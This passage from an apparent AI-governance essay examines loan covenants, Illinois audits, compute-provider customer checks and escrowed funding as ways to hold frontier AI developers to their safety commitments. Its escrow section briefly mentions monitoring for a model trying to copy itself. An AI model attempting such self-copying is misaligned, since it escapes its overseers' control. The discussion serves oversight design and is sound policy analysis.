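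Withholding loan money is a more believable threat, because the lenders keep the money and lose only some interest. It would be more believable still if lending stopped automatically after a bad audit and could resume only if nearly all the lenders agreed.

### How a safety term could fail

The company that signs the loan may not be the one that trains the models. A special purpose vehicle owns the racks that Anthropic leases, and a promise by the vehicle to test AI models carefully would not bind Anthropic. Anthropic's lease would have to contain the promise, and the loan would have to treat a breach of the lease as a breach of the loan. In the data-centre loans, Fluidstack's contracts would also have to include the term. Lenders could ask for this. Clifford Chance describes banks that help to rewrite customer contracts before they lend, and the contracts are so new that no market standard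 exists yet.

Borrowers might choose targets they can meet without effort. Du and colleagues cite a study by Aleszczyk, Loumioti and Serafeim in which sustainability-linked loans often had lenient targets on unimportant issues. If a loan penalised an AI developer for every incident it reported, the developer would have a reason to stop looking for incidents, so lenders should penalise late or missing reports instead.

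If a loan agreement requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, the developer can weaken that requirement by rewriting the framework. Illinois permits such changes if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Lenders could instead hold the developer to the version in force when it signed the loan agreement, or require it to get their consent before weakening the framework.

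Competition between lenders also limits what each can demand. If a safety term forced a developer to spend an extra $200 million a year on testing, a rival lender could omit the term, charge two percentage points more on a $10 billion loan, and still match the total cost to the developer. Lenders who insisted on the term could offer a discount, but the lower risk of an incident would save them only 0.2 points. They are much more likely to be able to keep cheap terms, such as a duty to report incidents.

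Lenders could try to prevent undercutting by agreeing to refuse any developer that rejects the term, but competition law often forbids rivals to agree on whom they will deal with. Although banks that make a loan jointly routinely negotiate its terms together, a pact covering every loan to a developer would be much riskier legally. A voluntary standard like the one for sustainability-linked loans is probably safer, since each lender decides for itself whether to use it.

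Finally, enforcing the loan could make matters worse if the chips went to a less careful developer. The contracts could require any new tenant to accept the same safety terms, but fewer companies would bid for the chips, so they would be worth less as collateral.

### Audits as evidence for lenders

Most of these terms need someone outside the company to judge whether the developer has kept its promise. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor and developer may not have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

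The auditor gets access to the full versions of the developer's safety documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The report also describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A lender could release each installment of a loan only if a report shows no unresolved material deviations, without employing its own AI experts.

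The audit is a limited test of safety. It covers only whether the developer follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Redactions may remove the details a lender most wants, although the loan agreement could let the lender's adviser read the full report in confidence. A yearly audit can also be many months out of date. Between audits, lenders could read the summaries of risk assessments that large developers must publish when they release a new model.

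The audits will also come too late for some of the largest loans. Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of Anthropic's June 2026 chip loan by summer 2027, before the first audit is due. Future lenders could use the loan contract to require an audit before 2028. The contract would also protect them if the law changed, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

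Loans could in turn give the audits more force. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the act gives private parties no right to sue. A lender could still enforce the terms of its own contract. The 25-basis-point step on a $10 billion loan would cost the developer more than eight times the largest fine for a single violation.

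### Checks by companies that supply computing

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing to check customers who use more than a certain amount, much as banks must verify who their clients are. Providers would also keep records, report high-risk customers and refuse service to those the government had barred.

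Providers could apply such a threshold using their own bills, which they usually base on chip-hours. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer needs about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, or about 29 days with 100,000 chips. A developer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work between providers, so the providers would have to compare records to detect this. Egan and Heim therefore asked the government to publish guidance on how competition law applies to sharing this information.

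In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers also verify what customers do and cut off those that break the rules. They think providers could probably tell from billing and hardware data whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it has used. But providers can't currently tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test without seeing its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope further research will let customers prove this without exposing their secrets.

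These schemes remain largely proposals in the United States. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced computing. An executive order that October was meant to require checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A cloud provider can cut off a developer's computing at any time, whereas a lender loses much of its power once it has paid for the chips. But a provider that cuts off a customer loses that customer's revenue, and a large cloud provider that trains its own models would be checking itself. Strict rules in one country might also drive developers to providers elsewhere, so Heim and colleagues argue that many countries would have to adopt such rules.

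Lenders could combine the two approaches by requiring neoclouds to check their customers. A loan agreement might let a neocloud rent very large clusters only to developers with a recent safety audit. The neocloud controls who uses its chips, so it could keep this promise, unlike one about how models are tested.

### Releasing money automatically

Under a more ambitious proposal, a third party would hold a developer's funding in escrow until the developer met agreed conditions. Sensors on the chips would measure how much computing the developer used, and cryptographic proofs would confirm the figures without revealing the developer's data. Software would halt the funding within milliseconds if it detected forbidden behaviour, such as a model trying to copy itself. Nobody has built such a system for AI finance, and the equipment it needs is still at an early stage.

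The idea arose in a discussion of charitable funding for AI safety. One critic replied that this money mostly goes to universities, non-profits and small research teams, so making it conditional wouldn't affect frontier developers. The critic thought the technology for verifying computing was promising, but mainly as a tool for governments.

Applying the idea to commercial loans would target the relevant funding and remove lenders' temptation to waive a breach. But reacting within milliseconds adds little when lenders release money every few weeks. Each safety condition would also have to be something software could measure. Software could measure the amount of computing far more easily than it could judge whether a developer had tested a model thoroughly or responded honestly to a bad result, so lenders would still need an auditor to make those judgments.
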